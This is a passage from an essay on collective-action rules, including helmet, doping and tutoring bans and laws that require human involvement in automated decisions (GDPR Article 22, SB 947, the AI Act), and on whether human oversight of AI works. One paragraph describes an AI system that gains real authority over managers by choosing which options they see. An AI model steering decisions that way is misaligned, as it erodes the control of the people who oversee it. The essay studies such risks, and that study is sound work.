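The example of the public address system is persuasive partly because a neighbour who refuses to take part harms nobody. In Hardin's pasture, the herder who adds a cow damages grass that the others need. Nozick accepted that people may sometimes be stopped without their consent. In his account of how a state could arise fairly, the dominant protection agency may forbid outsiders from using risky methods to enforce their own rights if it compensates them for the disadvantage. He did not think losses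 from ordinary competition violated anyone's rights, so he would probably not have restricted the insurers. But that conclusion depends on his view of which harms count, so someone who thinks a loss of human control over institutions is a serious harm need not accept it.

### Frank on contests for position

The economist Robert Frank thought many voluntary choices were less free than Nozick believed. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), he argued that people care about how they compare with others as well as what they have. When rewards depend on rank, one person can rise only if another falls, and everyone can end up working harder and harder to keep the same position.

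A 2005 column in the Taipei Times explains this reasoning with Schelling's hockey players. Parents bid for houses near good schools, but half of all children will still attend schools in the bottom half, so the bidding mostly raises house prices. A worker may take a dangerous job at $1,000 instead of a safe one at $900 to help his family bid. Economists would usually infer that he values the extra safety at less than $100. But if other workers do the same, none gains an advantage and all face more danger. We may therefore learn more about what people value from the rules they support than from the jobs they take.

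This is a good reason to distrust the claim that people who use AI must prefer a world in which everyone uses it, but it doesn't show that they prefer the opposite, since some workers would rather have the money than the safety. We need separate evidence of what people want, and it is often missing. The column states that hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, but cites no such vote. Frank's theory could also justify limits on nearly anything, because people compare themselves with others on almost everything, from homes to holidays.

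### Ostrom on groups that police themselves

While Nozick and Frank disagreed about when a government may impose a rule, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom questioned whether it has to. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she collected cases of people who had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without the ruin Hardin predicted.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each citizen to graze only as many cows on the common mountain pasture as he could feed through the winter. Compliance was easy to check, and the official who imposed the fines kept half of the money. British law also offered informers half of the fine, but a mill worker who reported his employer lost his job. The villagers of Törbel, by contrast, had made their own rules and were watching their equals.

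Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to share several features. Everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource, and the users had a say in the rules. The users, or people answerable to them, did the monitoring. Penalties usually started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had an inexpensive way to settle disputes, and the government let them organise.

Ostrom's evidence disproves Hardin's assumption that people sharing a resource must either ruin it or have a solution forced on them from outside, but it is harder to apply to AI. She studied fairly small groups whose members often lived side by side and expected their children to need the same resource, and some of those groups still failed. Insurers compete across borders, can hide how they make decisions, and may have owners who plan to sell within a few years. A profession such as underwriting might be closer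 to her cases if its members could see one another's work and exclude people who broke the rules.

### The helmet rule of 1979

In August 1979 the National Hockey League adopted the helmet requirement that *Newsweek*'s player had asked for. It exempted players who had signed their first professional contract before June of that year, if they also signed a waiver. Helmets had already spread without a league rule. Hockey Blog in Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020) quotes a joint statement by the league and the players' union that 70% of players had worn one in the 1978–79 season. The *Taipei Times* column is therefore wrong that players left to themselves "invariably" go without.

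Some of the players who still went without helmets really did prefer to. Ron Duguay liked how he looked, but mostly he found helmets uncomfortable (Barry 2019, *Helmet Holdouts*). Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* reports that the defenceman Doug Wilson thought he played better without one. Others doubted that helmets made the game safer. Brad Marsh wore one for several months after a concussion and said that opponents had never hit him with so many elbows and high sticks. If he was right, helmets encouraged rougher play, and the rule did less good than Schelling's story suggests.

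The exemption spared these men from a rule they had not expected when they began their careers. It also did the league little harm, because hockey careers are short. Ten years later fewer than a dozen players went without helmets, and the last, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. An exemption for companies would need an end date, because companies can operate indefinitely. Without one, exempt insurers that had already automated could keep their lower costs while new firms had to pay for human underwriters.

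For the 1992–93 season, the league made helmets optional for everyone, apparently hoping that fans would recognise its stars more easily on television. Barry (2016), in *The NHL's five most memorable gimmicks from the 1990s*, reports that only one more player, Greg Smyth, took his helmet off in regular play, and that he put it back on after somewhere between three and ten games. Brett Hull played an exhibition game without one but said that doing so was too dangerous for the regular season.

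By Levmore's test, this is good evidence that the rule had not forced most players to do something they disliked, although many of them had grown up wearing helmets. It also suggests that hockey no longer fitted Schelling's dilemma by 1992. If going without a helmet had still given every player an advantage worth the risk, many more would have taken theirs off. Wearing a helmet had become more like driving on the left, a habit that survived without enforcement. The hundred insurers would behave differently after a repeal, because each would still save 30 by delegating, even if all the others kept their underwriters.

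## Bans on doping and on private tutoring, 1968–2026

Doping and private tutoring both give each contestant a reason to do more than the others, and both are easy to hide at home. A referee can see whether a hockey player is wearing a helmet, but not whether a cyclist took a drug last week. Sports bodies and governments that wanted to limit doping or tutoring therefore had to decide how closely to watch people's private lives.

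Doping fits Robert Frank's account of contests for position. If two equally fast runners take the same drug, each is as likely to win as before, but both risk their health. Tutoring fits it too when universities admit a fixed number of students. But pupils also learn from extra lessons, so a ban that ends the wasteful contest may also reduce what they learn.

### Testing athletes

The International Olympic Committee introduced drug tests at the 1968 Games. The first athlete it disqualified, a Swedish pentathlete named Hans-Gunnar Liljenwall, had drunk beer to steady himself before the shooting event. A test on the day could detect a drug an athlete had just taken, but not steroids that a weightlifter had used to build muscle over the winter and stopped taking in time. East Germany's government exploited this weakness by giving steroids to thousands of athletes, many of them teenagers who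 did not know what they were taking, and testing them before they travelled so that they would not fail a test abroad.

Testers therefore began to visit athletes unannounced during training. The World Anti-Doping Agency, founded in 1999 and run jointly by governments and the Olympic movement, wrote a code that requires selected athletes to report their whereabouts. The European Court of Human Rights (2018) describes the French version in its summary of a case about the rule. At the start of each quarter, athletes in the testing pool had to say where they would be every day. For each day they also had to name a place and a one-hour slot between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. when a tester could find them. Three failures within eighteen months led to a penalty.

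The precise hour matters because some drugs leave the body quickly, and a tester who spends two days looking for an athlete may arrive too late. But the rule can end the season of someone who has never failed a test. The American sprinter Christian Coleman, the 100-metre world champion, missed the Tokyo Olympics because of three whereabouts failures in 2019.

### The privacy case of 2018

Five French sports organisations, 99 professional players and an international cyclist argued that the whereabouts rule violated their right to private and family life. The Court agreed that the rule interfered with that right. Athletes often had to give their home or holiday address, and a tester could then come to the door. The Court called the interference "particularly intrusive" (Van de Graaf, 2018) but found no violation.

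The Court accepted that the rule protected health, including the health of young amateurs who might copy their heroes. It also accepted that doping harms others, because it pushes out competitors who don't use drugs and deprives spectators of a fair contest. European governments broadly agreed that unannounced tests were necessary, so the Court gave France room to decide how to organise them.

The judges also counted the safeguards in France's favour. Registration in the pool lasted a year, and the authorities could renew it only after hearing the athlete. Athletes chose the hour and place of the visits, and could challenge both their selection and any penalty in court. The judges distinguished the visits from police searches, in which officers look for evidence of a crime and may seize property.

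The athletes had argued that the tests did not work, since so few came back positive. The Court replied that positive results might be rare partly because testing deterred doping. That is possible, but a low rate could equally mean that athletes have learned to avoid detection. The factory inspectors' conviction rate was ambiguous in the same way.

### Positive tests and anonymous answers

In 2011, Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar to estimate how many were doping. Each athlete thought of the birthday of someone close to them. If it fell between the first and the tenth of the month, the athlete answered whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken the doping rules in the past twelve months. The researchers saw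 only a yes or a no and could not tell which question it answered.

They could still estimate the total. About a third of athletes would get the harmless question, and half of those would say yes, or about 16.7% of all athletes. If 45.7% of the whole group say yes, the other 29% must come from the two-thirds who answered the question about doping. Dividing 29% by two-thirds gives the World Championships estimate of about 43.6%. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57.1%. Only 0.5% of the drug tests at the World Championships and 3.6% of those at the Pan-Arab Games came back positive.

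These estimates may be too high. Andrea Petróczi and colleagues later published lower estimates of 21.2% and 10.6%, based on a second anonymous method used at the same events. They also found signs that nearly a third of respondents at the World Championships had not followed the instructions. Raphaël Faiss and colleagues examined blood samples from the championships instead of relying on athletes' answers, and estimated that about 18% of endurance athletes had manipulated their blood.

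The survey also covered a whole year, while a drug test detects only what remains in the body that day, so the two percentages would differ even if the tests were perfect. Still, the lowest survey estimate for either event is about three times the share of positive tests at that event. The gap has not obviously closed, since laboratories analysed almost 290,000 samples in 2023 and about 0.8% showed a banned substance or method.

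Testing has probably reduced the worst doping. In professional cycling, extreme blood values became much rarer after testers began to track each rider's blood over time. But some of the most important cases came from informers. The cyclist Lance Armstrong passed tests for years but lost his titles in 2012 after eleven former teammates testified about him. They knew things that no tester could find out, and several received short bans in return for their help.

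### South Korea bans tutoring

South Korea tried to reduce competition for school places by abolishing the middle-school entrance exam in 1969 and, from 1974, assigning high-school places in the big cities by lottery. But students still had to compete for university, and families now looked for an advantage outside school. The number of private academies, known as *hagwon*, rose from 521 in 1962 to 2,615 in 1972, according to *韓国の学院法における「私教育」の位置づけ* (Tanaka 田中, 2009), a history of the Korean law on these academies.

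South Korea's military government under Chun Doo-hwan announced a ban on private tutoring in July 1980. It wanted to give poor children a more equal chance and relieve parents of the cost, according to the Cato Institute's *You'll Never Guess What South Korea Frowns Upon*, an opinion piece critical of the policy. Teachers and professors who tutored privately would lose their jobs. Secondary-school pupils could no longer attend academies, and the government told citizens to report tutors.

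An Act of 1981 prohibited private lessons, with some exceptions. People could still teach the arts, sport and technical subjects. Relatives in the same family register and some volunteers could help a child, and academies could prepare people who had left school to retake the university exam. Chong Tae-su, one of the officials who worked on the policy, later said that the planners had meant to restrict only "overheated" tutoring and had hoped it would fade away without a direct ban. Tanaka does not find this intention in the statute, which restricted all private teaching to deal with a problem caused by some expensive lessons.

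Wealthy families kept hiring tutors in secret and paid them more for the risk. The government began to loosen the rules in 1989, when it let university students tutor and allowed pupils to attend academies during periods set by the education minister. Surveys found that about 13% of primary-school pupils had private lessons in 1980 and about 73% in 1997. Rising incomes must explain part of this increase, and the looser rules another part, but the ban did not permanently change what parents wanted.

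### Why the Court struck down the ban

The Constitutional Court struck down the ban in April 2000. According to *Developments in South Korean Constitutional Law*, the court uses a four-part proportionality test much like the British one, and a law that fails any part is unconstitutional. The ban passed the early parts because the judges accepted that the state could try to reduce excessive tutoring and the inequality it caused, and that prohibiting lessons could help.

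The Court struck down South Korea's tutoring ban because it restricted far more than its aims required. The Act made private teaching illegal unless an exception applied, so it also caught cheap and harmless lessons that gave nobody an unfair advantage. The legislature could have targeted the practices that did the damage, such as extremely high fees or lessons sold by teachers with influence over a pupil's marks or admission. The Court also found that the ban's benefit did not justify its burden on parents' right to educate their children, children's right to develop freely, and tutors' right to work. The judges reasoned that the state had wide authority inside schools, but that parents had the first say outside them. Jung (2025), in *What's in Korea's ‘English kindergarten ban law?'*, quotes their view that there should be room for "parents' particular wishes to be realized".

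Private tutoring became legal, though tutors had to register and schoolteachers still could not tutor privately. A 2006 revision of the law let regional education authorities restrict academies' hours. Under the version Tanaka translates, the authorities had to stay within limits set by elected regional councils, consider pupils' health and schooling, and hear from parents first. In Seoul, academies had to close at 10 p.m.

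Academy owners, parents and pupils challenged the closing hours, and in October 2009 a divided Court upheld them. The rule aimed to protect pupils' sleep and health, support ordinary schooling and reduce spending. Pupils could still attend an academy until ten, and after that they could work with a private tutor or watch lessons online. The Court therefore considered the burden on families and academies small enough for the public benefit to justify.

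The judges had also changed their view of what the state may do. *사교육 규제에 관한 헌법재판소의 결정 논리 분석*, a comparison of the Court's rulings, argues that in 2000 the Court treated private education as a field that people govern themselves, where the state may intervene only in exceptional cases. In 2009, and again when it upheld closing hours in 2016, the Court stressed the state's duty to protect education. The comparison criticises the later rulings for accepting the state as a guardian that decides when children should sleep. That criticism has some force, but even Mill allowed the law to protect children from bad choices, and here parents often made the choice for them.

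### Closing hours in practice

The rule had popular support. When Seoul's council tried to extend opening hours in March 2008, protests by the public and teachers forced it to give up, according to Kang's *Hagwon May Extend Operation Hours* (2008). The following year, a presidential adviser proposed a national 10 p.m. limit enforced by the police. *Hagwon Curfew to Be Set at 10 p.m* (The Korea Times, 2009) reports that lawmakers and the education ministry rejected the use of police.

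The authorities paid informers instead. The Korea Times reported in 2010 that citizens could earn rewards for reporting academies that broke the rules. An early reward for catching an academy open late was 300,000 won, then about $240. Some people made a living from this and other reward schemes by filming offenders with hidden cameras. The rewards addressed a shortage of inspectors. *학원 교습시간 제한 조례의 위헌성 검토*, a legal article opposing the limit on teaching hours, had predicted that it would be hard to enforce because there were so many academies.

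A Korean informer could stand in the street and look for lit windows, whereas workers in British mills had to accuse their own employers. But paying strangers to collect evidence gives them a reason to trick people or report trivial offences, and it is much more intrusive when the lesson is in somebody's home.

The closing hours did not achieve their economic aim. Between 2009 and 2012, household spending on tutoring and the total time high-school pupils spent on it did not fall in regions with closing hours, compared with other regions. Pupils did sleep more, and they also spent more time on the internet for fun. We might expect tutoring to continue at the same level, because families could still use private tutors and online lessons, the alternatives that helped to make the rule constitutional.

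Korean families spent a record 29.2 trillion won on private education in 2024, according to the national statistics office. Four-fifths of pupils took part, and the average pupil had 7.6 hours a week. Households earning at least eight million won a month spent about 676,000 won per child, compared with 205,000 in households earning less than three million. Closing hours for academies may slightly favour richer families, who can more easily pay for a tutor at home afterwards.

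Newer proposals have met the same objection. A mother in Gimpo told Jung that a bill against English-language teaching for very young children would deprive middle-class families of affordable classes, while the rich could still send their children abroad. In 2016 the Court had unanimously upheld a narrower rule of this kind, which banned teaching most subjects in English to the two youngest classes in private primary schools (Chung, 2016, *English immersion bans constitutional*).

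Closing times still vary by region. The Asia Business Daily's *Attend Academies Until Midnight?* lists 10 p.m. in Seoul and several other places, 11 p.m. in Busan and Incheon, and midnight in Daejeon and Ulsan. Youth rights groups were then opposing a November 2025 proposal to let Seoul academies stay open until midnight.

### China's order of 2021

In July 2021 the central offices of China's Communist Party and government jointly ordered local authorities to restrict tutoring in school subjects for pupils in the nine years of compulsory education. The policy's stated aims were to reduce children's workload and families' costs, and to stop investors from distorting education. Existing tutoring companies had to become non-profit organisations, and local authorities could not approve new ones. Companies could not raise money on the stock market to teach these subjects. They could not teach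 them at weekends or in school holidays, and online lessons had to end by 9 p.m.

No elected legislature had debated the order, and companies had no constitutional court in which to challenge it. Local officials closed businesses quickly, and the education ministry reported that by October 2022 the number of companies teaching school subjects in person had fallen from 124,000 to 4,932. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people. Rules issued in 2023 added fines of up to 100,000 yuan for unlicensed teaching.

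Many lessons continued privately in flats, and some tutors advertised themselves as nannies or housekeepers. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that a black market had emerged, with some parents paying more than before. Families who could not afford a private tutor lost the cheaper option of a large class.

The order's effect on total spending and hours is harder to determine. The ministry's figures cover closed companies, and China publishes no equivalent of Korea's annual survey of family spending. So many companies closed that many children probably had fewer lessons, at least at first, but the reports of rising prices suggest that access became less equal among those who continued. Reuters reported in 2024 that officials were quietly allowing the industry to grow again, although the government had not withdrawn the order.

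### Which restrictions were authoritarian

The table judges the four restrictions by the five conditions.

| | Athletes' whereabouts (France) | Korean tutoring ban | Korean closing hours | Chinese tutoring order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elected legislature** | Partly | Not in 1980 | Yes | No |
| **General, public and open to review** | Yes | Only after 1988 | Yes | Public, but no independent review |
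| **Protects others or carries out people's wishes** | Yes | In part | Yes, for children | In part |
| **No milder means** | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| **No general surveillance or limits on speech** | Barely | No | Yes, for academies | No |

The whereabouts rule only partly meets the first condition, because its content came from outside France. *An exemplary illustration of the distinction between private life and data protection* points out that the standards come from the World Anti-Doping Agency, which is not a government body. French politicians could repeal the rule, but French athletes might then be unable to compete abroad. The rule barely meets the fifth condition, because it is surveillance by any ordinary definition. But it applies only to selected athletes, for a limited time, and they can escape it by leaving elite sport. A rule that made every citizen report a daily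 location would have none of these limits.

Whether the closing hours meet the fourth condition depends on the aim. A milder measure, such as advice to parents, would probably not have given pupils more sleep while they feared falling behind. But the closing hours did not reduce spending, so the fourth condition does not support them for that purpose. The Korean ban and the Chinese order fail the condition more clearly, because both governments could have restricted fees, late hours or conflicts of interest without acting against most of the industry.

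Chun's government, Korea's elected councils and the Chinese leadership all said they wanted to reduce costs and pressure on families, so this aim does not explain which restrictions were authoritarian. Korea's Constitutional Court accepted the aim even when it struck down the tutoring ban.

Breadth explains more, because a broad rule is harder to enforce without intruding on private life. An official can check whether an academy has closed by looking at the building, but enforcing a ban on nearly all lessons requires finding out why a student visits a neighbour's flat every Tuesday. A limit on how insurers use AI would resemble the closing hours for academies, while a ban on personal delegation would be closer to the 1980 tutoring ban. But breadth makes a law illiberal rather than authoritarian. Korea's elected legislators kept a general ban on tutoring for more than a decade after democracy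 returned, without the country becoming a dictatorship again.

In South Korea, Chun's authoritarian government asked citizens to report tutors, and a later democratic government paid people to report tutoring academies. The two systems differed in where informers had to look and whether the accused could get a fair hearing. France, also a democracy, monitored its athletes more closely than South Korea monitored its academies.

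The type of regime most affected what people could do about a rule they disliked. Korean parents and academy owners challenged the closing hours in court and lost, while other citizens protested to keep them. Those who wanted later hours could still campaign for them. A democracy could have adopted some provisions of China's 2021 order, such as the evening limit on online lessons, but Chinese parents and companies had no comparable way to overturn the order. When officials later relaxed enforcement, the companies still had no right to operate as before. They depended on official tolerance, which gave them a strong reason not to criticise the government.

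## Legal limits on automated decisions, 1978–2026

Inspectors can enforce a train-crew law by counting the crew. A law that keeps people in charge of decisions is harder to write, because it must define how much a person has to contribute. European legislators have been trying to define this since the 1970s. They wanted to protect the people affected by automated decisions, and paid little attention to how much work organisations were handing over to computers.

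### From the French law to the European directive

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed that French officials planned to link the files of government departments, using one number for each citizen. The outcry led to France's data protection law of January 1978. The law prohibited courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile. Other public bodies and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

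In 1995 the European Union extended the rule against sole reliance to all its members. Article 15 of its data protection directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated traits such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had explained in 1992 that an official may give a computer's output too much weight because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. The directive did not prevent this, because a company whose clerk approved every output unread could argue that the decision was not solely automated. Germany's highest civil court held in 2014 that a credit score fell outside the rule if it was only the basis for a decision that a person still had to make.

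### Article 22 clause by clause

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 deals with automated decisions in four paragraphs:

1. People have a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing", in the words quoted in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. The right covers only decisions that have legal effects for the person or affect him or her in a similarly significant way.
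2. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.
3. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give his or her point of view and contest the decision.
4. Even under these exceptions, an organisation may not base the decision on sensitive data, such as health or religion, without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also provide safeguards.

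Cancelling someone's benefits has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Recommending a film would not normally count as either.

The GDPR protects only living individuals, so Article 22 does not apply if a company owns the factory that our imaginary insurer refuses to cover. A sole trader might be able to rely on Article 22, but the insurer could argue that automation was necessary for the contract, or ask for her explicit consent before she applied.

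Article 22's consent exception makes sense in a law that protects the person an organisation makes decisions about, since she can give up her own protection. But it makes the article a poor tool for limiting voluntary delegation. If every customer consented, every insurer could automate all its decisions, leaving the market with no human underwriters despite the law. Article 22 also does not restrict personal delegation, so a sole trader can let a chatbot choose her insurer without anyone's permission.

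### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general account and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". Otherwise Article 22 would have had a large gap, because the agency would not be making a decision and the bank could say that one of its employees had made it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

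The judgment shifted the law's focus from who signs a decision towards what determines it. It could also affect a firm that sells AI recommendations to employers or insurers, even if its customers make the final decisions. But the Court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply, so a bank whose staff depart from the scores fairly often may still be outside it.

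### Changes in Britain and Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine if they inform the person affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected that the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

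The 2025 Act did improve the definition of a solely automated decision. It is now one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not be enough. But ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The Act requires much less of the intelligence services. The rule does not cover their decisions if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if nobody uses it.

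The European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that governments removed the change from an early compromise draft. According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), the governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. Article 22 therefore remained in force unchanged.

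Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals.

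These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that year, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of such systems and says the amendments mostly bought time.

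### California's No Robo Bosses Act

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill on automated management, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) reports that he considered its notice requirements too burdensome. In February 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a narrower bill that required notice only after an employer had used a system. Newsom signed it on 30 September. The state's labour federation sponsored the bill, while the Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

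The No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Suppose warehouse software flags a worker as too slow and recommends dismissing her. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), her employer may not rely solely on the software to discipline or dismiss her. If the employer relies on it primarily, a person must corroborate the decision using relevant information, such as her manager's evaluations or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the software's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

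The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the software and that a person reviewed the decision. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. In a legal dispute, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps workers considerably, because they could rarely find out how a manager used the software.

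The Act has weaknesses too. The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner recorded the worker as idle, a reviewer who looks only at the scanner's records will probably agree with the software. The Act does not define "primarily" or specify how much time or training reviewers need. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act and seek further remedies in court, but the text does not expressly let the worker sue. The Act also does not cover hiring or pay decisions. A union can waive the whole Act in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

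### Laws that reserve medical judgment

Some laws go further and reserve the judgment for a qualified person. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

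California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2026, along with AB 1979. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, AB 1979 would stop healthcare providers from using AI to independently perform any task that state law reserves for licensed staff. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, reports that Newsom has signed a law that keeps licensed health workers as the decision-makers in clinical settings.

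Review by a qualified person can still be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. A doctor had to sign any rejection made on medical grounds, but the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, too little time to read a medical file. Cigna replied that the process covered routine, low-cost tests and that patients had already received the care.

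### Enforcement in Europe and New York

Some European authorities have examined whether staff who sign off on automated decisions actually review them. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role was much more than symbolic. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because riders had no adequate way to challenge automated decisions about their work.

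Cases about automated decisions have been fairly rare. When Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna reviewed the law in 2022, they drew on just over seventy court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents, although the rules apply in about thirty countries. A job applicant whom software rejects usually doesn't know that Article 22 of the GDPR could help her.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many were probably making solely automated decisions without all the safeguards the law requires. Many did not acknowledge doing so, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers had volunteered, so firms with more to hide may well do worse. The ICO found that meaningful human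 involvement conflicted with efficiency most clearly when employers rejected candidates. An employer with thousands of applications and ten interview slots has little reason to pay someone to reread the rejected ones.

New York City began enforcing its law on hiring algorithms in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools must commission an annual audit for bias by race or sex, publish a summary and notify candidates, but the law does not require a human to make the decision. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

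Employers that published nothing did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly. An employer that decides its tool falls outside the definition need not publish anything, and outsiders cannot check whether it is right. A regulator with the power to demand records could check, but New York City relied mainly on complaints. The state comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

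Laws that apply only when a machine decides alone, or nearly alone, also create a bad incentive. Instead of spending money on proper safeguards, an employer can pay somebody to click "approve" and argue that the law no longer applies. This is usually cheaper, unless a court or regulator examines what the person does.

### Whether human review changes outcomes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. He thought the policies could also do harm, since the promise of oversight makes officials more comfortable with a faulty system and gives them a reviewer to blame. He wanted agencies to show, before using a system, that it was suitable and that oversight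 of it would work.

Experiments in 2025 largely supported his view of reviewers. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. They were not filling real jobs, so they may have taken less care than a recruiter would. But when Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions, the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

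Training may not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and asked them to diagnose each one. Doctors who saw correct AI advice on every case scored about 85%. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored about 73%. The trial was small, but these doctors had more training than most reviewers get.

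Reviewers can also make good decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. People's changes tended to add errors when the AI was more accurate than they were. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026, so the problem may have grown. A legislator who wants human review to improve accuracy needs evidence from the particular task. Others may want it so that people keep their influence over institutions, but nominal oversight does not achieve that either.

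### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in 1997 why a person with the right to decide may not be the one who decides. They distinguished the right to make a decision (formal authority) from effective control over it (real authority), which usually belongs to whoever has the information. A company director can reject any proposal from her engineers, but if she generally trusts them and doesn't understand the proposals, she will accept what they recommend.

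In their model, the boss has probability *E* of learning enough to judge a proposal, and the subordinate has probability *e*. When only the subordinate is informed, the boss follows his advice, so the subordinate has real authority in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. Suppose an underwriter studies one file in ten properly and an AI system makes a recommendation on every file. The system then has real authority over 90% of the files, although she has formal authority over all of them.

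If the system is wrong about 5% of 10,000 files, it makes about 500 errors. The underwriter studies 1,000 files, so she can expect to find about 50 of the errors and will approve the other 450. Her employer could report that she overrules the system in 0.5% of cases. A careful underwriter would have the same rate if the system were wrong only 0.5% of the time. We therefore cannot judge whether oversight is nominal only from how often reviewers overrule a system.

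*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to commercial AI. If a system chooses which options managers see and how to describe them, it can acquire real authority while the managers keep the right to sign off on decisions. The company that trained the system then also has some influence. Park compared a model before and after its developer trained it to follow certain values, and found the later version much less likely to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a good reason to. A customer can reword its instructions to a model it does not control, but cannot undo this training.

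### Designs that avoid nominal oversight

An employer can raise *E* by giving reviewers fewer files and more time. This reduces the savings from automation, so a law may have to require it. Reviewers also need evidence other than what the system selected. Under SB 947, that would mean talking to the warehouse worker's supervisor instead of rereading the scanner data.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the program made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs least, so firms are unlikely to adopt them to please their staff.

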